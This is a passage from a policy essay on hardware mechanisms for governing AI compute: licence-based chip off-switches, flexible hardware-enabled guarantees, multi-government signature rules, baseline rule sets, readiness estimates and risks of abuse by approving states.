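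*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design in which thousands of tiny circuits on each chip generate random numbers and send them to an authority, which signs them and returns them as licences. Each circuit checks its licence and adds to its usage allowance, which then falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing some essential task and the chip no longer works properly. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip. He leaves open who should sign the licences.

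If any one of the nine founders can switch off chips like these, the chips in effect run on a licence that all nine must keep renewing, much as all EU governments must renew the sanctions on Russia. Drafters could instead require fewer than nine signatures. The table assumes that each founder independently signs for a safe project with probability 0.95 and for a dangerous one with probability 0.2.

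| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Chance that a safe project gets its licence | Chance that a dangerous project gets its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | Any one founder | 63% | Almost zero |
| Five | Any five founders | Over 99.9% | 2% |
| One | Only all nine together | Almost 100% | 87% |

On these figures, a five-signature rule looks best, though it would be less reliable if the founders voted as a bloc, as would a council. Licence length also matters. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down legitimate work. But a seized cluster of 39,000 H100 chips could perform about 2.3×10^25 FLOP in a week, 23 times the training limit in both AI drafts.

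### Rule sets that several governments sign

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let chips enforce more complicated rules. Petrie and colleagues propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors all data going in and out. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secrets. The guarantee processor could produce trustworthy reports, for example that a training run stayed below a FLOP limit, and could also block any computation that breaks its rules.

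Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine who should control such a rule set. In their basic version, a few major states or blocs act as approvers, and all of them must sign each update. Each update expires after, say, three months, so nobody can keep using old rules indefinitely.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling computation "would have significant potential for abuse", because the governments in charge could use it for their own ends. Their main protection is to require every approver's signature, but this also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Under the alternative, a *k*-of-*n* vote, a majority could, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, perhaps to make that country share its technology. Aarne and Petrie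 expect major states to insist on a veto for that reason.

Expiry makes the veto more powerful. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, every chip could lock, so any approver could demand concessions for its signature. In the worst case, an approver could find a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuse to sign for everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. If that fraction is too small, a few states could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for their own data centres. With only three approvers, a majority rule lets any two threaten the third.

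They also propose limiting the system to specialised AI chips and to genuine threats to international security. Their least coercive option is to use the chips only for verification, which they think gives governments no new power to restrict anyone. That claim seems too strong where an agency can punish a company for refusing to provide a report, but a wrongful punishment would at least need a human decision that a court could review. They also suspect that verification alone would be more stable. If one side got around rules enforced by the chips, its rival's chips would still be locked, whereas under verification alone the rival could respond at once.

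### A baseline as a bill of rights

When a rule set expires, a flexHEG chip could fall back on a baseline rule set instead of shutting down. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, because no later update could take away the computation it guarantees. It would let small clusters with slow outside connections run anything, and let larger ones run particular programs that the authorities had approved as safe.

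The small-cluster rule would help the hospital that adapts a model to read X-rays. The work takes 10^20 FLOP, or a little over a day on one H100 at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, so the hospital could do it even if the agency misread the treaty and refused a licence. The South Korean company with 160 chips would probably be too large to qualify.

The baseline is useful because governments can't easily change it, but this also makes mistakes permanent. A loophole would stay open, and a model that the authorities irrevocably approved might later turn out to be dangerous. Petrie and colleagues consider a baseline very hard to build into early versions. The chips could instead accept only updates that restrict future rule-making, but nobody yet knows how to write "no rule may disadvantage a particular state" precisely enough for a chip to apply it.

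### The technology in late 2026

None of these multi-state locks exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale and puts joint cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest category, "speculative", because there is no prototype. Designers haven't settled how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories or what happens if a signatory doesn't respond. The paper rates off-switches on chips one step higher, as needing research and development.

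Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering of computation, and that the metering would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies started now, it would reach that point between 2032 and 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would keep working for years with few or no guarantees.

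Some of the components are closer to being ready. *EnclaveX* (2026) notes that Nvidia's recent AI chips include secure enclaves, which protect data even from the company that operates the machine, but users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes secure modules for model weights as a possible basis for multilateral verification.

Technology for checking chips' locations is also advancing, mainly to support American export controls. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told a congressman they could implement the chip tracking in a proposed law, which the industry's association had called "potentially infeasible". In December, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's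 *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). China would have good reason to distrust an AI agency's location checks if they were built on technology designed by American companies.

### Control of the design

Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a guarantee processor to the same specification. Every device would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could exploit a hidden flaw in its own processor. Other countries could trust the device as long as the two blocs didn't collude. South Korea faces the same risk of collusion under the Coalition draft.

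International staff would also have to watch the factories and test samples. If they examined one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. This would protect a limit on training fairly well, since breaking that limit takes many chips. It would do little to protect model weights, because a single compromised device might be enough to leak them.

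Software updates create a similar problem. A government's signature on an update is a real check only if its own experts understand the code, and a small country may have to rely on the experts of the state that wrote it.

### What to lock

A lock can confirm that six governments have signed an order, but not that the order is justified, so it will open even if the six want to harm a competitor. Petrie and colleagues also point out that a chip used to search for software flaws can't detect whether its user intends to repair them or exploit them. The signatories therefore need to know a lot about a training run, and Sastry and colleagues warn that these details may be commercially sensitive. Adding key-holders makes secret abuse harder, but it also makes a leak of these details more likely.

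Locks could also prevent a lawful response to an emergency, because the approvers might need days to agree on a stricter rule. Even after they signed it, a chip whose current rule set is valid for three months might not have to install the new version for weeks.

Joint consent seems better suited to releasing model weights and loosening limits than to ordering a pause. If a director-general used her emergency power to raise the training limit for a friendly company, the company's chips would keep enforcing the old limit. She could still order a pause, subject to a time limit and review.

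Under the Coalition draft, a lock that needed only American and Chinese signatures would mostly duplicate the veto those countries already have. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of smaller states could act as a single approver. If an exemption also required that bloc's signature, the United States and China could not quietly excuse each other's companies from the training limit, at least on chips with the lock. Both countries could eventually make chips without it, so inspectors would still have to monitor the factories.
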